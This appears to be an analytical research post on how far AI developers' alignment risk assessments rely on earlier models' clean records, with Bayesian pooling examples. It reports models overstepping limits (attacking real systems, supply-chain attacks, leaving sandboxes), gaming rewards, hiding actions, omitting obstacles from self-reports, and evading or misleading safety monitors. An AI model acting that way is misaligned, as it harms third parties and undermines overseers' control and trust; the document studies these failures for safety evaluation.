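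The threshold calculation in the section on past good behavior shows how much depends on this judgment. It assumed 95 percent confidence that aims carry over between models, and a 10 percent chance that badly aimed predecessors would keep a clean record. On those assumptions, a new model had a 1.5 percent chance of bad aims. If badly aimed predecessors had a 50 percent chance of escaping notice, the figure would be 5.5 percent. Anthropic gives good reasons to expect that it would have noticed something, but it gives no probability, so a reader can't tell which figure is closer to its view.

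### The conditions that would void the argument

Anthropic calls alignment "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior. Its February report on Opus 4.6 therefore lists conditions that would cast doubt on applying its conclusions to later models. Some concern reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts, or episodes, that score well. The table gives the conditions most relevant to earlier models, with a possible statistical interpretation of each.

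| Condition in the February report | Possible reading in terms of pooling |
|---|---|
| At least 5 times the RL episodes of the previous model, or pretraining gains worth 5 times the computing power | The new model may not belong to the old family, so *w* should rise |
| Reasoning gains over Opus 4.6 worth at least three months of early-2025 progress | A clean test may no longer distinguish a safe model from a deceptive one |
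| A new way of reasoning that moves much more of it out of readable text | Same |
| Less than half of Opus 4.6's failure rate on tests of the ability to commit sabotage | Same |
| Major new concerns in an updated alignment audit | The new data conflict with the prior |
| An unexpected and extreme misaligned act by a model that had already been audited | Conduct in tests may not predict conduct in use |

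The company wrote these conditions down before the next model arrived, and several include numbers. This lets readers check them later, which they couldn't do with a general statement that two models are similar.

When one of these conditions is met, someone has to reconsider *w*, but the old conclusion may still be true, and the condition doesn't determine what the new value should be. Anthropic says that these conditions would undermine its claims "in the absence of further investigation and evidence", so a new investigation can restore them. For a model built on the same base as Opus 4.6 with similar training, Anthropic suggests that a lighter audit might be enough.

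The two conditions also use different baselines. The three-month condition compares every later model with Opus 4.6, so small gains eventually add up to a breach. The fivefold condition compares a model with the previous deployed model that the report covers. If each new release becomes the baseline for the next, three successive fourfold increases in RL would multiply the number of episodes by 64 without meeting the condition. A developer could fix this by measuring from the last model that had a full assessment.

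### Less weight for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. The accompanying risk assessment, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026, revised April 10), acknowledges that the capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases, so it gives the continuity argument "less overall weight" than before.

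The company still argues that, in the aspects of development that matter most for alignment, the earlier models provide some evidence that Mythos Preview is unlikely to have dangerous coherent goals. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The new model very probably met the condition about reasoning, since a jump larger than any between previous releases is unlikely to amount to less than three months of early-2025 progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on developers' safety documents, later described the jump as equivalent to several release cycles. The fivefold condition is harder to judge because benchmark scores don't show how many RL episodes a developer used or how much computing power an improvement was equivalent to.

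Anthropic investigated again, as its February conditions required. It assessed the alignment of the new model, Mythos Preview, reviewed its training tasks, monitored its behavior during training and examined its ability to act covertly. Anthropic found no sign of coherent dangerous goals and called the model the best-aligned it had released. It also found that the model would sometimes take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions of it had in rare cases hidden what they did.

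Anthropic also discounted some of its older evidence. One of its main studies used deliberately misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4. Mythos Preview was much more capable, which the company said significantly limited its confidence that the results still applied.

In February, Anthropic thought it very unlikely that any model "at or below the current frontier" would hide bad aims perfectly without some visible failures first. In April, it made this claim only for models up to the level of Opus 4.6. The claim still supports trusting the predecessors' clean record, but it no longer covers the model under assessment, Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had to rely on continuity in training and on direct evidence about that model.

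"Less overall weight" could mean almost any reduction, and the size of the reduction can change the developer's decision. In the running example, the component for a break is Beta(1, 99) and missed harm is 20 times as bad as needless delay. If *w* starts at 5 percent, 100 clean runs are enough for the developer to release the model. If a large jump in capability raises the starting weight to 20 percent, the same runs lower it only to 12 percent, and the developer holds the model back. The April document leaves unclear whether Anthropic had in mind a change of that size, a smaller one, or a much larger one.

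Most outsiders also have to take the similarity of the models largely on trust, even though the weight given to the earlier model's record depends on it. In the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic redacted text right after saying that the differences from Opus 4.5 were small enough for experience with that model to be informative. In the April update, it redacted text right after saying that a valid continuity argument remained. Anthropic says both redactions protect intellectual property, which is understandable because training details are valuable to competitors. It made the unredacted text available to its technical staff and planned to show it to some outside reviewers.

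Mythos Preview will also add less to the record of its model family than its predecessors did, because Anthropic gave it only to selected customers and fewer outsiders could notice odd behavior. Anthropic sees an achievable way to reduce the problems it found in this model, but it clarifies in the revised document that it means similar failures, not all future alignment risks. This excludes new kinds of behavior for which the earlier models provide no rate.

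### The change from "very low" to "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the same explanation, attributing the rating to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures.

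The August report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Its continuity argument has the same structure as before. The earlier, less capable models had similar training, and severe misalignment affecting most of their behavior would probably have come to light. None did, so such misalignment is unlikely in the new models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that much of the case depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models probably lack strong abilities to undermine oversight covertly. The company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

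Whether Model 2 counts as similar to its predecessors depends on the measure. According to Mowshowitz, it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Overall, Anthropic judged the improvement to be smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Neither the index nor the test measures how well Model 2 could recognize a test or hide its aims.

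According to Mowshowitz's summary, the company's individual claims would have supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less sure of them. In pooling terms, the center of the estimate stayed roughly the same while the range around it widened. The basic shrinkage formula would not have widened the range.

But the incidents may also be a reason to move the center. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic overlooked unintended internet access in its evaluations, including the intrusions into real websites, until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. If its monitoring could miss that, the apparently clean record of earlier models is weaker evidence than the company had assumed. In the threshold calculation, if the chance that predecessors with bad aims would escape notice rises from 10 to 30 percent, the chance that the predecessors had bad aims rises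 from 1.1 to 3.2 percent, before accounting for any doubt about continuity between models.

The objection has limits, because a test environment with a faulty network setting is different from a model with secret goals, and monitoring everyday work inside the company is different from reviewing old test transcripts. Still, the argument from silence depends on somebody having looked in the right place, and here nobody had until another company's problem gave them a reason to.

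### When earlier models grade the new one

The record of earlier models also matters to Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 in a less obvious way, because Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models carried out or scored parts of the alignment audit. Opus 4.5 also checked proposed changes to the company's code and rated the RL tasks for signs that they might reward power-seeking, giving none more than 18 out of 100.

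Anthropic says it trusts these graders mainly because people spent dozens of hours reviewing their work. It also says Opus 4.5's good behavior in real use gives some assurance that the model didn't subtly sabotage the evaluations. So Opus 4.5's record supports both the prior for Opus 4.6 and the accuracy of Opus 4.6's test results. If the two models shared a hidden flaw, the prior and the test results could both be wrong for the same reason.

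A calculation with invented numbers shows how serious this can be. Suppose a model has dangerous aims, and three separate checks each have a 20 percent chance of missing them. If the checks fail independently, all three miss the aims 0.8 percent of the time. Now suppose half of each check's failures come from one shared cause, which occurs 10 percent of the time and makes all three fail. Each check still misses the aims 20 percent of the time, but the chance that all three miss them rises to about 10 percent.

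Nothing in Anthropic's documents suggests that the real overlap is this large, and the human reviews reduce it. The August report included an assessment by Claude, which, according to Mowshowitz, also raised the concern that training might have made the alignment tests less informative. A model from the same family can evidently find fault with the developer's case, but its agreement should count for less than an outsider's because the model may have the flaw that the reviewers are looking for.

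### Comparisons in OpenAI's and Google's reports

In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol compares both models with GPT-6 Astra. Most alignment scores were similar, but both new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read a model's reasoning.

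A comparison like this avoids the main fault of a strong prior because OpenAI reports the new model's results without adjusting them toward the old model's. OpenAI deserves credit for listing the two regressions openly, since a summary that pooled them with years of better behavior might have hidden them.

A finding that a new model behaves like its predecessor is reassuring only if the tests still catch as large a share of misbehavior as before. Suppose the predecessor misbehaves in 2 percent of runs and testers detect half of those cases, so they report a rate of 1 percent. If the new model misbehaves in 4 percent of runs but evades the monitor better, so that testers detect only a quarter of the cases, they will again report 1 percent even though the true rate has doubled. Whenever a developer reports that a new model is better at evading monitors, it should also estimate how much that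 could have lowered the model's other misbehavior scores.

Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon runs to 217 pages. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes its length but complains that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a way that always put Argon ahead. He says the clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

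The statistical problem is the choice of pool. If two predecessors misbehave in 0.05 and 0.2 percent of runs, a new model that misbehaves in 0.1 percent has double the rate of the first and half the rate of the second. A developer who picks the comparison after seeing the results can report an improvement by choosing the second. There may be innocent reasons for switching predecessors, such as an older model lacking a score on a newer test, but a table of every available predecessor on every measure would show whether the choice changed the result.

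Argon also recognized evaluations much more often than earlier Gemini models did. Mowshowitz sees mixed evidence on how much this affected its results, but such a large change still makes its scores harder to compare with its predecessors'. Anthropic's approach has an advantage here because the company explains why it thinks the record of earlier models still applies, so critics can challenge each step, while a column of scores leaves the same assumption unstated.

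### What outside reviewers can add

Bowman and colleagues explain that Anthropic published its pilot report with two reviews. Anthropic researchers Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote one, and METR, an independent organization that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote the other. In response, Anthropic made further edits, mainly to clarify the situation as of that summer rather than to add safeguards.

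Reviewers are especially important when tests of the new model are weak. AISI describes evaluations for signs of misalignment as "still nascent". To lower the estimated chance of bad aims from 10 percent to 1 percent, an analyst needs evidence that divides the odds by 11. If the alignment tests can only halve the odds, the record of earlier models and the other arguments must divide them by another 5.5. A low rating may then depend mostly on evidence about the predecessors, even if the tests of the new model take up most of the pages.

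Anthropic would presumably answer that it never relies on the tests alone. It combines them with monitoring during training, examination of the model's internals and evidence that the model is bad at keeping secrets, and it lists safeguards in case the conclusion about the model's goals is wrong. This is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, but the argument is hard for an outsider to weigh because nobody has said how much of the reassurance comes from each part.

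Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on April 29, 2026. It authorizes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust did not request a review of the August report. Mowshowitz would have requested one, and the case for it seems strong. The report covered a model that the public will never use, and a reviewer with access to the unredacted text could have compared the model's training with that of earlier models and judged how much their record should count in assessing it.

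## Did the AI models of 2026 behave as their predecessors' records suggested?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models of 2026 matched or improved on their predecessors in many tests of everyday work, but some behaved much worse than earlier models in difficult hacking tests. In September 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of runs of a full simulation, compared with 6.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5.

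### GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside the scope of a test

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the rates of completed supply chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people will install. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how AISI set up the test. The model faced a cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to every action, so no attack could reach a real system. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, which normally block this kind of activity.

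Help Net Security gives the percentages but not the number of runs. The percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, but also many larger totals. Suppose an evaluator had seen only Astra's first 20 runs, had found attacks in 6 of them, and had started with a Beta prior centered on Sol's 6.3 percent.

| Prior for Astra's rate | Weight of the prior | Estimate after 6 attacks in 20 runs |
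|---|---|---|
| τ of 1 percentage point | 589 runs | 7.1% |
| τ of 4.5 points | 29 runs | 16% |
| τ of 10 points | 5 runs | 25% |
| τ of 1 point, plus a 5% weight on a flat regime-change component | varies with the data | 24% |

Under the narrowest prior, the evaluator would have concluded that Astra was hardly different from Sol, with a 95 percent range of about 5 to 9 percent for Astra's rate. The middle value of τ, 4.5 points, is the standard deviation of the two earlier models' rates, and two models are far too few to estimate a spread.

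Even under the narrowest prior, the chance of 6 or more attacks in twenty runs was only about 1 in 700. An evaluator who checked whether the prior conflicted with the new data before pooling them would therefore still have noticed the conflict. The direction of the change was also foreseeable from the rates for GPT-5.5 and Sol, but a straight line through them gives 12.6 percent for the next model, less than half the rate AISI found.

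OpenAI's system card, published at Astra's launch, reports a lower figure from AISI: 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. The conditions may have differed, so the two results shouldn't be combined. The card also reports that Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs when AISI made it clearer that the internet was off limits. That change in wording reduced the rate thirtyfold, while the rates for Sol and Astra in the later comparison differed by a factor of less than five. A model family's record from tests with clear instructions would have been little help in predicting how Astra behaves when the instructions are ambiguous.

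### An old tendency with greater ability

Astra's attacks seem to be an old tendency that now appears more often. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI counted an action as cheating if it served the task's goal but was out of scope or explicitly prohibited. By that definition, Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

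Sol had also acted outside a simulation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in tests with live internet access. OpenAI says two of them were Sol's and notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. The software developer Simon Willison considered the attacks unsurprising, given the open access and disabled classifiers.

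Greater ability may explain part of the increase. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra broke into AISI's most heavily defended simulated network in all 11 completed runs, while Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, but the difference between the generations is still large.

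AISI's comparison counted completed attacks, which require both the willingness to start and the skill to finish. If Sol had been as willing as Astra to start an attack but only about a fifth as likely to finish it, the models would have produced the observed rates. AISI also found that Astra engaged in other unsanctioned activity more often, which suggests that willingness increased too.

One part of Astra's conduct was new. It asked for permission before attacking in 81 percent of cases, according to the system card, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is still an improvement, because a human supervisor could have refused, but an evaluator who compared only the attack rates would have missed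 this change.

According to AISI, the main limitation of these results is that Astra was aware of the simulation. If it attacked only because it correctly judged the targets to be fake, it could attack real ones much less often.

### Where Astra did better than Sol

OpenAI ran many of the same tests on both models and found large improvements. These are some of the results. The hacking, command and warning tests used the highest reasoning setting.

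| Behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehavior flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Attacks on a forbidden target during very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Attempts to get around a refused command | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to work around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Obeying improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Destructive actions in workplace tasks | 2.9% | 0.0% |
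| False data labels in Apollo Research's test | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

The coding comparison is probably the best evidence of improvement. OpenAI took past tasks from its staff's work, kept the earlier conversation in each one fixed, and had both models produce the next turn. A monitor flagged conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. If the flags were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance alone less than once in 1,000 times. The flags fell by a similar proportion in tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, which is close to the behavior in the running example.

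Astra's results in OpenAI's forbidden-target test and AISI's test are difficult to reconcile. In both, a model stuck on a hard problem could attack something outside its assignment. Sol did so more than half the time in OpenAI's test and Astra never did, but in AISI's test Astra did so far more often than Sol. OpenAI's forbidden targets were part of the surrounding test system, while AISI's were outside projects on a simulated internet. OpenAI had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in training, and Astra may have learned to respect one kind of boundary better than the other. Pooling both results as "unauthorized attacks" would have hidden this difference.

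A strong prior would also have hidden the improvement. Suppose an evaluator centered a prior on Sol's 55.4 percent and then saw no attacks in 20 runs of Astra. The estimate for Astra would still be 55 percent with a τ of 1 percentage point, and 30 percent with a τ of 10 points. A developer who underestimated the improvement this way could keep using the worse model.

The difference between generations in destructive actions depended on the safeguards. OpenAI normally gives its agents a policy that tells them when to ask the user for confirmation. With that policy, Sol and Astra both had a destructive-action rate of 0.0 percent. The overall rate of misaligned outcomes in these workplace tasks fell from 18.8 percent without the policy to 8.0 percent with it for Sol, and from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for Astra.

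Apollo Research, which supplied the false-label result, warned against drawing strong conclusions from Astra's low rates because it had only three days for testing and Astra often mentioned being evaluated. The LessWrong commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues more broadly that a developer can't base general claims about alignment on the number of flags in mundane tasks. That seems right for rare and severe misbehavior, but the drop from 73 flags to 34 is useful evidence about the ordinary overreach that the coding comparison measured.

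### The incidents in Anthropic's tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed analysis of four incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents involved seven runs and four models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had given it to them.

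Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. The research model broke into an unrelated party's system and stopped after it recognized a real company's name. The early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems. It had tried to abandon the task before then and kept trying to afterward, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping.

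Anthropic blames recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified the systems as real in about 1 percent of its steps.

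Anthropic concludes that this was not a new kind of misalignment. It had already described milder forms of both tendencies, such as Claude Mythos Preview's reckless search for user credentials and Claude Fable 5's excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation. The incident with the early Opus 4.6 supports this view because it happened in January, months before the others.

However, this conclusion depends on how broad the categories are. "Biased reasoning" covers both an excuse for price-fixing in a simulation and hours of attacks on real systems, and an evaluator who had seen only the first probably would not have predicted the second. The attacks seem best described as an old tendency that did much more harm because of greater ability and accidental internet access. Mythos 5 also seems to have shown this tendency at an unusually high rate.

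### What the audits had missed

Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release audits had indicated misalignment this severe. The company had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, so it had no data on how often earlier models would misbehave in that situation.

Anthropic also discounted a smaller warning. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without early training tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic's alignment tests showed a small regression in the version without these tasks, but its scores were generally close to Mythos Preview's and within the variation the company had seen between earlier training runs. Staff found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

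This was an informal kind of shrinkage, because Anthropic judged a worse result against the model family's normal variation and treated it as unimportant. That was reasonable given the scores alone, but Anthropic also knew it had changed the training in a way that could affect this kind of conduct, which was a reason to give the family's record less weight. It now calls leaving out the training tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through the same training process and trained it with a wider set of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy averaged 2.8 and the released model averaged 4.1.

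The search for past incidents also had gaps. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 test transcripts and missed the January incident, so it was unaware of that incident in February and April, when it cited the lack of warning signs from earlier models. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This makes the rest of the record much more informative than it was in the spring, although the search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial filter selected.

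One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A clean record from such a monitor is weak evidence about models whose mistaken reasoning can also mislead the monitor.

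### Rates across Claude models

Anthropic then built simulated tests based on the incidents and ran them on eight of its models. In the hacking scenario, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and an automated auditor tried to bring out bad behavior. Anthropic reports the share of 150 runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system. The second scenario involved ordinary software work that a model couldn't finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

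| Model | Severely harmful action in hacking scenario | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking scenario, Mythos 5 differed sharply from the family. The four models above it in the table average 27 percent, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and its rate was more than six standard deviations above that average. The comparison leaves out Mythos Preview, which is probably the most relevant predecessor.

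With a prior built from those four models and only 20 runs of Mythos 5, 16 of which went badly, the pooled estimate would have been 49 percent. With all 150 runs, it would have been 73 percent. Either figure would have alarmed Anthropic before release. Pooling would have understated the problem, but Anthropic missed it entirely because it had no suitable test.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 returned to about the level of the earlier models. On this measure, Mythos 5 looks like an exception rather than the start of a new family, which is consistent with Anthropic's account of the missing training tasks. Anthropic emphasizes that the two newer models improved on Mythos 5, but they did not improve on Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. The difference between Opus 5's 31 percent and Opus 4.7's 22 percent is small enough that chance could explain it.

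Attempts to leave the sandbox followed a different pattern. Anthropic's caption describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, but the chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, at 70 percent. Mythos 5's rate was typical of earlier models, and later models tried much less often. A prediction based on the family record would have been fairly accurate for Mythos 5 but far too pessimistic for Mythos 5.1.

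Biased reasoning has also become less common. Anthropic ran 12 scenarios five times on each of its models and scored the results from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged roughly 4.5 to 5.9, Mythos Preview about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 less than 2. Mythos 5 was slightly better than the earlier Opus models but clearly worse than Mythos Preview. Since the earlier Opus models reasoned at least as badly, biased reasoning alone can't explain why Mythos 5 did so much worse in the hacking scenario.

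A third scenario copied parts of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. None of the eight Claude models carried out the attack. As a positive control, Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained on tasks that rewarded cheating, and this version attacked in 38 percent of runs. A model like that would have less than a 1 percent chance of completing ten runs without attacking, but a model with a different reason to attack might still pass.

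Anthropic now includes all three scenarios in its standard pre-release testing. It is also adding runs with thousands of steps, more impossible tasks and groups of agents working together.

### Why these cases can't show how often families break

Most of these comparisons exist because something went wrong, and models that behaved as expected attract fewer investigations, so we can't use them to estimate how often a new model behaves differently from its predecessors. Developers also wrote new tests, changed graders and tightened instructions after the incidents, so test conditions differed between generations.

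Tests built from an earlier model's failures can also make the next model look better than it is. Suppose two models each fail 10 percent of all tasks, but their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of tasks the older model failed, the older model would fail nearly 100 percent and the newer one about 10 percent, although neither is better overall. OpenAI chose extremely hard problems for its forbidden-target test after similar problems had featured in the Hugging Face attack, so some of Astra's advantage over Sol could come from this effect. Anthropic based its hacking scenario partly on Mythos 5's incident, so the scenario may exaggerate how unusual that model was.

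AISI's result for Astra is more striking because AISI based its test on attacks by earlier models. That should have favored a newer model, yet Astra did worse than Sol. The test could instead have been biased against Astra if AISI adjusted the scenarios while testing it.

The published record also omits discarded versions, which can make a model family look more uniform than it is. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing the model game its rewards and write notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned. The company resumed training from an earlier copy and changed the training tasks.

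To estimate how often new models depart from their predecessors' behavior, developers would need to choose the tests in advance and run them unchanged on every release, including the uneventful ones. Even then, the estimate would cover only behaviors that someone had thought to test. AISI, which based its test on past incidents, describes how to find failures that earlier models never showed as an "urgent and open technical question".
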